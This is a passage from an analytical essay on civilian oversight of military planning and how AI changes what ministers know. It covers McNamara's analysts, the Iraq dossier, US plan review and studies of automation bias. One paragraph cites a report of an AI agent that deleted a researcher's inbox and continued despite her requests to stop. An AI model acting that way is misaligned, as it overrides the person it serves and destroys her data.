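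Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith describe the work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry if they reached their targets, and that 800 would destroy 77 per cent. McNamara could use this to resist requests for more missiles without first winning an argument about each target on the air force's list. The analysts also examined the often-quoted figure of 175 Soviet divisions. They found that many were far below full strength, and that even a full Soviet division was much smaller than an American one. NATO's position in Europe no longer looked hopeless, so a defence without nuclear weapons became a serious option.

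Senior officers resented civilians who had never commanded troops and who seemed to value whatever they could count. The Vietnam War made this criticism famous. David Halberstam, in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), portrayed McNamara as a man misled by his own statistics. The army measured progress partly by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to exaggerate. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, and most respondents said the counts were often inflated.

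Enthoven and Smith answer that their office had little part in deciding how to fight the war. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the record partly supports them. In 1967 the American commander in Vietnam asked for about 200,000 more troops. Enthoven's analysts argued against this because the enemy started most of the fighting and could limit its losses by avoiding battle. President Johnson approved a much smaller increase. The criticism therefore applies better to McNamara's faith in reports from the field than to the idea of giving a minister his own analysts. But the analysts worked largely from the army's data, and nobody in Washington could calculate how long North Vietnam was willing to keep fighting.

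### Iraq's supposed weapons

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of intelligence chiefs and senior officials, writes agreed assessments for ministers. In March 2002 it described intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". That September, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword to a published government dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion.

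The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Intelligence staff believed the original report referred to short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not say so, and some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus. Another report, from a new source, reached London while officials were drafting the dossier. The Secret Intelligence Service restricted this report so tightly that the defence ministry's experts on chemical weapons never saw it. These experts thought the dossier's wording was too strong, but their superiors relied on the new report to overrule them. The service withdrew that report in July 2003.

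The American government's classified estimate of October 2002 recorded the State Department's dissent from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version omitted many of the qualifying phrases and the names of the agencies that disagreed.

Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reported on the British failures in July 2004. His inquiry found that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence and given readers the impression that the evidence was firmer than it was. It also criticised how the cabinet had discussed Iraq. Ministers did so 24 times in the year before the war, but mostly from spoken briefings, and most of them never saw the good papers officials had written. Butler wanted governments to separate assessment from advocacy more clearly when using intelligence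 in public. He also wanted the committee's chairman to be someone with long experience of dealing with ministers and beyond their influence, and so probably in the last job of their career.

Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, had a wider remit and more documents. It concluded that the government had presented the threat with more certainty than the evidence justified, and that the committee should have told Blair so. It recommended that ministers debate any future intervention together and challenge every part of it. Restoring the lost caveats would not have met this criticism, because ministers who had read them all would still have needed a chance to ask about them.

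### The American review of contingency plans

American law now gives civilian officials a formal role at the start of planning. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, in title 10, requires the Secretary to issue, at least every two years, written guidance on preparing and reviewing contingency plans, with the president's approval and the advice of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The guidance must set objectives and priorities, specific nuclear policy, and the "policy and strategic assumptions" behind military planning, including the role of foreign partners. The planning duty dates back to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, and GAO's *Defense Reorganization* (1991) found that the Pentagon's guidance was consistent with that act. A separate section makes the Under Secretary for Policy, a civilian, responsible for policy guidance on how commands prepare these plans and how the department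 reviews them.

The duty to issue guidance does not by itself oblige the Secretary to look at any particular plan. That comes from the Department of Defense's *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020), an instruction that Mark Esper approved as Secretary. Its review of a contingency plan normally has three steps:

1. **Mission analysis.** Civilian and military leaders agree on the aim, the assumptions and what would count as success. The Secretary can ask for more options while the plan is still at an early stage.
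2. **Concept approval.** The Secretary checks the proposed course of action and its assumptions, with a description of the courses that planners considered.
3. **Plan approval.** The Secretary considers the risks, the danger of escalation, whether transport would work under attack, and which decisions the Secretary or the president would have to take during the operation.

In the sea deployment described earlier, the assumption that the port would open within two days should come up at the first step, when a second harbour is still easy to add. Kaiser Wilhelm II faced such a question about Moltke's plan only when the trains were about to leave.

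The instruction also addresses the main weakness of the old nuclear reviews. It requires commanders to supply the data and analysis behind a plan, including its most secret parts, and civilian officials are supposed to analyse them independently. The case for this kind of access is stronger than for any other tool in these histories. Written guidance from three presidents had failed to produce real limited options, and a few analysts found out why once they had the targeting data. Independent analysts would have achieved much less without the data, as British weapons experts discovered when their own government withheld the crucial report from them.

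Repeated review has a more mixed record. Kennedy received SIOP briefings in both 1961 and 1962, but a second summary from the same staff could not replace a check on whether the plan had changed as he wanted. The Pentagon's procedure is meant to provide that check by requiring the Under Secretary to monitor what happens to the Secretary's decisions. Commanders must also report in writing any new condition that makes a plan much riskier or less feasible.

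The instruction makes less provision for dissent. After each review with the Secretary, officials write a memorandum that lists who attended, summarises the discussion and records the decisions, and the Secretary or the Under Secretary signs it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs gives an independent view of the military risk. The instruction does not specifically require the memorandum to record who disagreed and why. The American estimate on Iraq supports adding that requirement, but it also illustrates the limits of doing so, because a written objection helps a decision only if the people deciding read it.

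Much still depends on how a Secretary uses the procedure. The Secretary sets the number, timing and agenda of the reviews and can conduct them entirely by letter. Two levels of officials review each plan first, so they can settle a disagreement before the Secretary hears of it. The instruction defines a contingency plan as one made for a hypothetical situation, "outside of crisis conditions". A Secretary who must approve a new plan during a crisis may have only hours for questions that this procedure spreads over several meetings.

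## How does AI change what officials know and ministers do not?

The planners who wrote the American nuclear war plan could at least have explained to Frank Miller's analysts why it had no real limited options. If a minister asks the same kind of question about a plan that software helped to draft, officials may not be able to answer it.

AI affects three separate gaps in knowledge. First, officials know things about a plan that the minister does not. Second, officials cannot fully trace how the model produces its output. Third, the supplier knows things about the model that the ministry does not. The main theories of civilian control deal with people with motives and careers, so they apply much better to officials and companies than to software.

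### The expert and the political master

Early in the twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, compared the political master to a dilettante facing trained experts. He thought this held whether the master was a king, an elected president or a parliament. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber accepted that armies and diplomats need some secrecy, but thought officials kept far more secret than necessary. Even Frederick the Great, an absolute monarch, could not abolish serfdom by decree, because his officials ignored the decrees as the passing ideas of an amateur.

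Weber also argued that an absolute monarch is more helpless against officials than a constitutional monarch, who hears public criticism of them through parliament. The absolute monarch hears only from the officials. A minister reading a secret war plan is closer to the absolute monarch's position, since hardly anyone outside the ministry can see the plan and object to it.

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that civilians could accept knowing less than their officers. Under what he called objective control, civilians make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy and leave officers autonomy within their own profession. In return, officers stay out of politics and stand "ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority, a phrase quoted in FPRI's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil Military Relations* (2013). The argument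 has force because officers usually know better than a minister how to load a convoy. But it requires a boundary between policy and professional detail, and the scoring rule in a planning system involves both. A number that trades three days' delay against a higher risk of escalation looks like a technical setting, but choosing it is also a policy decision.

Eliot Cohen, another American political scientist, denies that any such boundary exists. Cohen (2002) calls the hands-off arrangement the "normal" theory and complains that political and military leaders keep preaching it when they must know that it does not work. He prefers an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides argue bluntly throughout a war and the civilian has the final say. His models are Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. According to *Supreme Command*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, they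 learned enough detail to ask their generals uncomfortable questions, but did not dictate to them. Cohen thinks American civilians studied the wrong details during the Vietnam War, and neither cross-examined the officers who favoured a strategy of attrition nor made them debate professionals who disagreed.

Iraq complicates Cohen's argument. In 2003 he credited Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, with using the unequal dialogue to get a smaller and faster invasion force. Two years later he said he had never dreamed that the civilian and military leaders would treat the occupation as secondary. Hard questions help only on the subjects a minister thinks to ask about. Software that gave quick, detailed answers about the invasion could have made it even easier to neglect the occupation.

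The unequal dialogue also assumes that a general who recommends something has reasons and can give them when pressed. An officer who passes on a model's ranking may have no reasons to give.

### Why an official might depart from instructions

Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, treats civilian control as a principal-agent problem, the kind that economists study between employers and employees. The minister, as principal, wants something done, and the armed forces, as agent, do it and know more about it. Feaver calls officers "working" when they pursue what civilians want and "shirking" when they pursue something else, however energetically.

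Advice is especially hard to supervise. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's approach suits African democracies, compares the military adviser to a car mechanic, who profits from recommending the most expensive repair to an owner who cannot judge what the car needs. An officer who dislikes a mission can likewise exaggerate the threat or the cost. According to Feaver, civilians want to make the key decisions in substance as well as in name, and to choose which decisions they leave to the military. If staff accept a planning system's default ranking, they may hand over part of a decision that the minister never agreed to delegate.

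As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an official would gain 2 units by steering the minister towards a preferred plan, and would lose 10 if the minister found out and imposed a penalty. A purely self-interested official departs from instructions when the gain exceeds the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the penalty:

2 > *p* × 10

This is true whenever *p* is below 0.2, so the minister needs a better than one-in-five chance of finding out. Feaver adds that detection does not always lead to punishment. If ministers punish only half the cases they detect, the chance of detection must be above 0.4.

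Ministers and presidents sometimes let insubordination pass. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two American cases where they see little doubt that it occurred. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but President Clinton did not dismiss General Colin Powell, who had blocked Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

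AI could make both detection and punishment less likely. A slanted assumption is harder to find among thousands of model inputs than in a ten-page paper, and an official caught slanting one can blame the software. If the chance of detection fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the penalty would have to rise above 20 to deter the same official. Checking would also take more time and skill, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that principals monitor less closely when monitoring takes more effort.

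Few officials make such calculations, and many would report honestly without any threat. Feaver allows for this by counting honour among the things officers care about, along with policy and autonomy. But ministers cannot see how much a particular official cares about honour, which is one reason they monitor officials.

### Why penalties do not deter a model

The prospect of a penalty influences officials because they have careers, pensions and reputations to protect. A language model has none of these. Its output depends on its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and on the text and data it receives, and a reprimand after a bad plan changes neither.

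Developers use "rewards" and "penalties" in training, but these are numerical signals that adjust the model's weights. The process is more like recalibrating a gunsight than warning a soldier. A threat typed into a prompt might also change the output, because models respond to whatever text they receive, but nobody could safely rely on the effect.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an AI agent that rapidly deleted the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta and continued despite her requests to stop. It later produced an apology that said she was right to be upset. This apology is no evidence that the agent would stop next time, whereas the same words from an official might mean that the official had learned something or feared losing the job.

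Officials therefore need tests and constraints to control a model. They could give the model a planning problem with a known flaw, such as a port too shallow for the ships, and count how often it flags the flaw. They could also change the stated aim from speed to a low risk of escalation. If the model still ranks the courses of action in the same order, the minister's aim is probably having no effect on the ranking. Constraints limit the harm from faults that the tests miss, for instance by giving the model no way to delete a rejected course of action or issue an order.

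Lower error rates and better checking can reduce the number of false statements that reach a minister, but penalising the model cannot. Suppose a draft contains 500 factual statements, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors. Two false statements will reach the minister. Halving the error rate or catching nine-tenths of the errors would reduce that to one. The threat of a penalty can still influence the officials who choose the model, test it and certify its drafts.

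CNAS also warns that a model might selectively give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. Analysts could then mislead the minister without anyone intending it, so this is not shirking in Feaver's sense. Because the analysts would be sincere, a minister skilled at spotting evasive officials would notice nothing wrong.

### Forty courses of action and three places in the paper

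Large organisations influence their leaders partly by choosing what to show them. *The Two Faces of American Power* (2009), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, argues that political leaders rely on government organisations for information and that these organisations also define the leaders' options. It says that by the time of the crisis, the American military had become almost a black box to politicians, with its own language, regulations and secrets.

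A planning system can produce far more alternatives than a human staff, which makes the choice of what to forward more important. As a second illustration, again with invented numbers, suppose that a system drafts 40 courses of action for the sea deployment. Six of them fit the minister's aims best, and staff forward three at random. The chance that none of the six reaches the minister is

34/40 × 33/39 × 32/38 ≈ 0.61

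Even if staff were unbiased and acted in good faith, the minister would see none of the best courses about 61 per cent of the time. A longer paper would be a poor remedy, because staff would have to forward 12 courses to bring that chance below 10 per cent, and a minister in a crisis is unlikely to read that many.

In practice, staff would use a ranking to pick the three courses. If the ranking reflected the minister's aims well, all three would come from the best six. If it rewarded speed and the best six were slow, the result could be much worse than picking at random. Suppose that, at each pick, each of the six was a tenth as likely to be chosen as any other course. The probability that none of the six reached the minister would then be about 95 per cent. A strict ranking by speed would be certain to exclude all six if at least three other courses were faster than all of them.

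The minister could not tell from the three courses alone whether the ranking was good, because all three might be competent plans. To judge it, the minister would need to see the scoring rule and the 37 courses that staff left out. Human planners discard courses too, but an officer who rejected the second harbour can usually remember doing so and explain why, whereas perhaps nobody read most of the 37.

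Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) discusses an article in which Elise Annett and James Giordano call AI systems on American military networks "epistemic actors" because they select data and present options to commanders. The phrase conveys the systems' influence, but it can obscure the people who chose the data and the scoring rule. Those people can answer a minister's questions, and the minister can overrule them.

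### When advice costs too much to overrule

In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published by War on the Rocks, the political scientist Risa Brooks expects AI to widen the knowledge gap between civilians and officers. Civilian appointees will need technical training to oversee military work, and they may struggle to challenge arguments that rest on machine output. They may also fear that officers are using the technology to disguise their own policy preferences. Brooks presents this as a risk and gives no case of it happening. Even if it never happens, a minister who suspects it may discount honest advice.

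Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, worries that ministers will find AI-backed military advice too hard to reject. A general's unaided judgement is an opinion that a minister can contest. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the figure. Echevarria argues that AI analysis of past wars would make such estimates more credible and so harder to dismiss. Politicians could still legally overrule officers but would have little to gain from it, because the American public trusts officers more than politicians, and being wrong in wartime can end a political career.

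Brooks thinks that civilians might react the other way and disbelieve advice they cannot understand. She recalls a 2016 Go match in which the program AlphaGo played a move so strange that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the room to think. Neither writer has evidence of how ministers behave, and Echevarria calls his own article speculative. Echevarria's prediction seems more likely where an inquiry might follow, because a minister who ignored a warning that came true would have more to explain than one who followed the same advice as everyone else and turned out to be wrong.

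Still, Echevarria's argument depends on software earning a record of good predictions. His comparison is with West Point's American football team, which consults analytics when deciding whether to risk trying to keep the ball. A team faces that choice many times in a season and learns the result within seconds. A defence ministry may mount one large reinforcement in a decade, and it never learns what would have happened under a different plan. A planning system's forecast could therefore have the prestige of statistics even though the system has little record of good predictions.

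There is also a case for making good advice harder to overrule. Echevarria thinks Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz were badly wrong, and asks whether a more equal dialogue might benefit the country. Feaver would reply that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong". The two views conflict less if officials separate forecasts from recommendations. A minister can accept an estimate of how many troops an occupation needs and still choose to send that many, risk sending fewer, or not go at all.

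### Prediction, judgement and a more complicated ministry

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* explains why forecasts and recommendations need different treatment. In his account, today's AI automates prediction, broadly defined as filling in missing information. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Similarly, a planning system might put the chance that a neighbour responds with force at 15 per cent, but it is for the minister to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

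Lindsay expects good data and sound judgement to become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. Both depend on institutions, because people have to agree on data standards, repair the software, decide what to predict and settle disputes about goals. He concludes that armed forces that use more AI will also rely more on people. War makes all of this harder, because it is rare and full of surprises, and the participants often disagree about its aims. Lindsay thinks logistics and administration are better candidates for automation, which fits the transport command's experience in the war with Iran.

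He also borrows a list of conditions under which machine learning works well. One is that nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached a decision, but the unequal dialogue consists largely of demands for such explanations. Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new, and models have improved greatly since then. They now readily give explanations, but these are not always true.

The extra people that AI requires can add to what a minister doesn't know. Suppose the estimated sailing time rises overnight from six days to nine. An intelligence analyst knows that a new report arrived, a data engineer knows that one port's records failed to load, and a contractor knows that the model changed. None of them is hiding anything, but the minister can get a full explanation only if somebody puts the three facts together. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller have examined AI's effects on the organisations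 that decide whether to go to war, where a confused answer could matter even more.

Lindsay sees a further problem in how ministries buy AI. Most policymakers struggle to evaluate claims about what military AI can do, while contractors and the officials who sponsor a project gain from overselling it. The minister may therefore depend on the same people for the plan and for assurances about the software used in writing it.

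### What the supplier knows

Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) calls this dependence on companies "epistemic delegation", meaning that states rely on private systems to produce, organise and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. The term does not imply that companies have replaced commanders or governments.

Weber described something similar long before software. He thought that only private businesses knew more than officials, and only in their own field. Businesses lose money when they make mistakes, whereas an official who publishes a wrong statistic may lose nothing. Businesses can also keep secrets more safely in their books than the state can in its files. An official who knows more than the minister may therefore know less than the supplier.

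Dependence alone does not give a supplier power over a ministry. Weber observed that slaves had been indispensable to economies in which they held no power. A ministry that can inspect, test and replace a model can rely on it heavily and still control it.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes six things that a state should control:

- which outputs may inform which actions
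- how the system assigns tasks to its parts and to human reviewers
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses to do, and when it must refer a matter upwards
- the logs and other records needed for a review
- final approval of a recommendation

A ministry could keep final approval and still lack control if the supplier effectively determined the options and the model's behaviour. Suppose a supplier updates its model on the second night of the deployment, and the smaller harbour drops from first place to fifth in its ranking. If officials cannot rerun the old version or read the logs, they cannot tell whether conditions at the harbour changed or only the software did.

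Feaver's calculation also applies to a supplier, which has contracts and a reputation to lose. Detection is the difficult part, because the supplier may hold the evidence. A supplier can also disagree openly with a ministry, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

### How AI could narrow the gap

AI could plausibly help ministers more than it helps the officials they supervise. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued that new technology was giving civilians better ways to monitor the armed forces, and that officers could see their autonomy shrinking as a result. They expected officers to respond by bargaining over how many resources the president would commit to a crisis. Their article is about monitoring operations and predates today's planning systems, but software could also help civilians monitor plans.

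A planning system can easily save every draft, instruction, score and rejected course of action. Human planners have never kept so complete a record. With a full log, a minister's analyst could search the 37 rejected courses for one that used the second harbour, and see which rule had lowered its ranking. Software could also find every plan in the ministry that assumes a port will open within two days. A language model could quickly do a first check of a plan against the minister's guidance, though people would have to confirm its findings.

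Better records could also deter a self-interested official from using the software to hide information. If its searchable logs raised the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected penalty in the first illustration would rise from 1 to 5, well above the gain of 2.

A minister may not need to know as much as the staff. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that uneven information can be an advantage. They cite research in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. In their scheme, AI organises reports from the field and sends each unit only what it needs. They also warn that senior leaders who can see everything may start to micromanage. For example, a minister with a live view of a naval convoy could spend an evening on the order of sailing and never ask how a neighbouring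 country might react.

Their argument is strongest where a commander has stated the intent clearly and the software filters information to serve that intent. It is less reassuring when the minister is meant to supervise the people doing the filtering. Three well-chosen courses of action are better than 40, but the minister still needs some way to find out how staff chose them.

Logs can record a model's inputs and outputs, but these may not explain why the model recommended one course over another. And logs help a minister only if someone independent of the planners can read them, as Miller's team could eventually read the targeting data.

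### Do rival analyses inform a minister?

A minister could hire analysts with their own AI system. The idea of seeking rival expert advice is older than McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis. Weber describes rulers who surrounded themselves with councils to keep "one expert in check by others", though he could not say in general how well this worked. Brooks and Echevarria both expect civilians to seek their own machine advice, and Echevarria predicts an arms race in which each side buys better analytics. Ministers and officers would then argue about whose system to trust, and the company with the best record would become a third voice between them. Echevarria doubts that this voice would reliably strengthen the political side.

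A rival analysis informs the minister if it shows why it differs from the staff's. In a hypothetical version of the sea deployment, the staff's system gives an 80 per cent chance that the convoy will arrive within ten days, and the minister's analysts give 45 per cent. A minister who sees only these two figures has to decide which experts to believe, and may well choose those with the more welcome answer. If the analysts can show that nearly all of the difference comes from the system's assumption that the port will open in two days rather than seven, the minister can telephone the host government to check. If the difference comes from how much weight each side gives to escalation, the minister is entitled to decide what that weight should be.

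The two analyses also need to be independent. Suppose each team misses a false assumption 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If they use the same supplier's model and the same intelligence reports, both could miss it close to 20 per cent of the time, and their agreement would make the minister more confident for little reason. McNamara's analysts had a similar problem with the army's data on Vietnam.

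Cohen's criticism of the civilians in Vietnam suggests that rival analysts would be more useful questioning the planners in front of the minister than sending the minister a second paper. The questioning can continue until both sides agree on where they disagree. This takes time that a minister may not have, and some disputes will remain too technical for the minister to judge. For example, two models might handle winter storms differently, with nobody able to say which is right. The minister would still learn that the arrival date was uncertain, and could ask for a plan that worked even if the convoy came a week late.

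## Do senior decision-makers question AI advice?

Logs, rival analysts and direct questions help a minister only if the minister doubts a recommendation enough to use them. People misjudge machine advice in two opposite ways. They may accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt (automation bias), or reject its advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative (algorithm aversion). Writers on military AI worry mostly about automation bias, but algorithm aversion can do as much harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

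Researchers have found plenty of scepticism about AI among officials, officers and cadets, but much less evidence that these groups are more sceptical of unsound advice than of sound advice.

### Sixteen British officials and a fictional election threat

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to a minister's situation. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces intelligence assessments for government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute to find out how analysts should present AI-derived intelligence to national security decision-makers. The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also included a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several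 departments and agencies discussed a fictional election security crisis, using assessments that drew on outputs from a plausible but fictional machine-learning classifier.

The officials scrutinised this intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All of them disliked relying on a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that a person could follow. A minority asked for technical details, such as the system's past performance and training. The group trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They would have used the output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes action.

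The distinction between events and causes is sensible but hard to apply to a military plan. In the sea deployment, "twelve ships have left the neighbour's harbour" is a claim about an event, and officials could check it using another satellite. But a ranking of courses of action depends on claims about causes, such as that a visible naval escort will deter the neighbour rather than provoke it. Those claims may be built into the scoring rule, where officials who would have doubted them never see them.

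Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 participants. Those who had it led the conversation and left the others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted knowing very little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". This is a problem for the collective debate that the Chilcot inquiry recommended after Iraq, because a cabinet committee could meet in full while only two or three of its members discussed the evidence. The silent members might refuse to decide, as this participant did, or follow whichever colleague sounded most expert.

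The exercise fits Risa Brooks's expectation that civilians will disbelieve machine advice better than Echevarria's expectation that they will find it too hard to reject. But it recorded what officials said about the advice, and did not measure whether they could tell a correct output from a wrong one. Officials also lose nothing by asking for more assurance in an exercise, whereas in a real crisis the ships might sail while they waited for it. Hughes and colleagues add that the participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

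### Briefings, accreditation and a single rating

Hughes and colleagues proposed writing assessments in layers, with a main text that any reader could follow and technical details available on request. They also proposed basic AI training for senior decision-makers and their staff. Before a major decision that depended heavily on AI-derived intelligence, experts would offer a short, optional briefing on the system's limits. A national programme would accredit systems that met minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and records of bias, and each agency would then check whether an accredited system suited a particular problem. In 2024 the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards of this kind.

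The people who most need layered reports and optional briefings may be the least likely to ask for them. The participants who fell silent in the exercise would have had to request a technical annex in front of colleagues who already understood it. Hughes and colleagues want the briefings held immediately before the meeting because senior people are busy, but a minister who learns of a serious flaw ten minutes beforehand has no time to order another check. A briefing the day before would be more useful when events allow.

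They also expect that briefings may eventually become unnecessary as decision-makers grow more comfortable with AI. Greater comfort is a doubtful reason to stop the briefings, because people can get used to a system without it becoming more reliable.

The most debatable proposal is to combine what analysts know about a model into one rating. It would work in three steps:

1. The analyst sees several technical measures, including error rates and the origin of the training data.
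2. The analyst reduces them to two: how accurate the model is, and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. The analyst merges those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps determine the standard terms for likelihood and confidence in the final assessment.

Ministers have little time, so some simplification is unavoidable. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. But a single rating can hide which kind of error a system makes. To use invented numbers, suppose two classifiers each examine 1,000 ships near the port, 20 of which are laying mines.

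| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Minelayers found | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Harmless ships wrongly flagged | 2 | 20 |
| Ships classified correctly | 980 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |

Both classifiers could receive the same rating if they had been equally consistent in the past. Yet Classifier A misses nine minelayers in ten, so the minister learns almost nothing from its report that a channel is clear. Classifier B missed none, though half of its alarms were false. An analyst would see this difference at the first step but could lose it at the second.

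Past consistency is also a weak guide when conditions change. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models deteriorated over time, as new data drifted away from the training data. A crisis is likely to produce such drift, because an adversary preparing for war behaves differently from one at peace. A minister might also misread the rating as a forecast, but a model can be rated high-confidence while estimating only a 30 per cent chance of mines.

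Officials could keep the single rating and add one plain sentence about the most damaging mistake the system is likely to make. For Classifier A, they would write that it misses most minelayers.

### Cadets and the aircraft test

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment to count how often people take advice that the researchers know is wrong, which the British exercise did not do. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after getting advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

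The pattern they found resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrust, those with some knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If ministers follow the same pattern, a basic briefing on AI could lead some who were wary of it to trust it too much. Training would then have to include practice at catching a system's mistakes, as well as an explanation of how it works.

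Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

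In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, skill at the task and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

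The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The adjustment should account for some of this difference. The cadets had also volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and they took the test three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

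The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is better evidence about automation bias than about aversion to AI advice. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of all trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. But only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so cadets "rejected" it nearly nine times out of ten. The measure counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, and many of these cadets had probably given the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

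The cadets switched answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. In this experiment, advice from the "extensively tested" system was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust, but it would be so only if such labels were accurate. Officials may likewise trust an accredited system more, so careless accreditation could make wrong advice more persuasive.

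### Officers, strikes and explanations

Israeli personnel showed distrust in a more realistic setting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

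These results seem to conflict with the anonymous claim that Israeli reviewers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each name. Participants in a study may take more care than tired officers in a war. Another explanation, from Kahn and colleagues, is that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of the system reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept before a strike. If they are right, reviewers could have been as sceptical as the participants in the experiment and still approved the strikes because the rules required it. A minister worried about automation bias should therefore ask who set that level, as well as how carefully people apply it.

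In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between human and AI sources. According to the abstract, such explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations. But higher approval is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, and neither account reports whether explanations helped people refuse bad ones. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs prompt users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

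A paper for a minister should therefore favour claims that somebody can check, such as the assumed opening date of a port, over a list of the model's reasons. Officials can test little in a sentence like "The system ranked the deep-water port first because of its capacity and rail links", even though it sounds informative.

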